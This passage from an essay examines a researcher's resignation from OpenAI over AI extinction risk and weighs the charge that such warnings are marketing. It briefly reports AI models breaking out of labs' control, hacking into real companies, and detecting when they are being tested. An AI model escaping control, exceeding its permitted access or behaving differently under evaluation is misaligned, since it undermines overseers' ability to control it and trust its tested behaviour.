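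The summer's incidents could explain much of this table, as well as Coxon's resignation. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their models' break-outs about a week apart. Coxon told Axios that those incidents had made the danger evident. If the same events frightened him, his colleagues, Amodei and the regulators, some of what happened after his thread would have happened without it.

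The labs kept building AI. Nolan reports that, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. There is no public sign that the thread interrupted that work. The thread's most likely achievement was making extinction an ordinary subject for politicians to discuss and a harder one for executives to avoid.

### Is it just marketing?

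Critics were accusing Anthropic of "doom marketing" months before Coxon resigned, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). They argue that a company makes its product sound impressive by calling it dangerous. Some add that the leading labs want regulation that would keep smaller rivals out.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most careful case that warnings about AI also sell it. He accepts that the risks may be real and the speakers sincere. He argues that, "intentional or not", the warnings lead customers to assume that a technology able to end civilisation can "surely handle some work emails".

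He may well be right about the effect. But if every warning about a powerful technology, even a sincere one, also advertises it, then the effect is not evidence about whether the warning is true. For example, a fire officer who says that a new fuel is explosive also confirms that it contains a lot of energy.

The motives of the people involved are easier to examine. Coxon still had some financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI equity, but accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility was unlikely to raise its value. Hubinger and Marks presumably own Anthropic shares. If they wanted to sell the company's products, they could have said that its models were frighteningly powerful and that Anthropic knew how to control them. Instead, weeks before a share offering, Hubinger said that the company had no plan. Anthropic's response, which praised its safeguards, sounded much more like advertising.

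Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects the case for doom, suspects Coxon of advocacy rather than salesmanship. He says that Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", before working at any lab. He also says that a foundation that funds work on AI risk gave Coxon a scholarship, though he concedes that some of the details are online gossip. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so Coxon had clearly planned the publicity.

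People who resign with a message usually plan the announcement, and doing so is not dishonest. Goertzel's point about Coxon's past is more useful, because if Coxon was already worried about AI when he arrived, his fear is weaker evidence that something inside the labs alarmed him. Goertzel still thinks the fear is heartfelt.

Outsiders can check some of the claims that the three men made in their September warnings, although Axios objected that they couldn't. The objection is correct about Hubinger's 10% figure, which no test could confirm. But Marks mentioned models hacking into real companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported such incidents. Coxon said that models can detect when they are being tested, which outside evaluators can investigate if a lab gives them access.

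The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes the argument rather than the motives behind it. He says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that making today's language models bigger won't be nearly enough. In his view, the labs avoid this problem by claiming that their models will work out the rest on their own.

This is the best kind of objection, because readers can weigh it without deciding whether Coxon is honest. But it has become harder to defend. Anthropic has since told investors that its models do a growing share of its research, so AI helping to build better AI is no longer only a promise. That doesn't prove the process will end in superintelligence, and Newport could still be right that something essential is missing.

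Fortune's Emily Forlini made the more practical complaint that Coxon never told ordinary readers what to do. He suggested a temporary ban and asked lab researchers to speak up, but a nurse or a bus driver could do little with either. If Ruth goes public, she could ask for something that a reader can support and an official can carry out, such as a law requiring labs to report every model escape within a few days. This would also make her harder to dismiss as an advertiser, because the request would be awkward for her employer.
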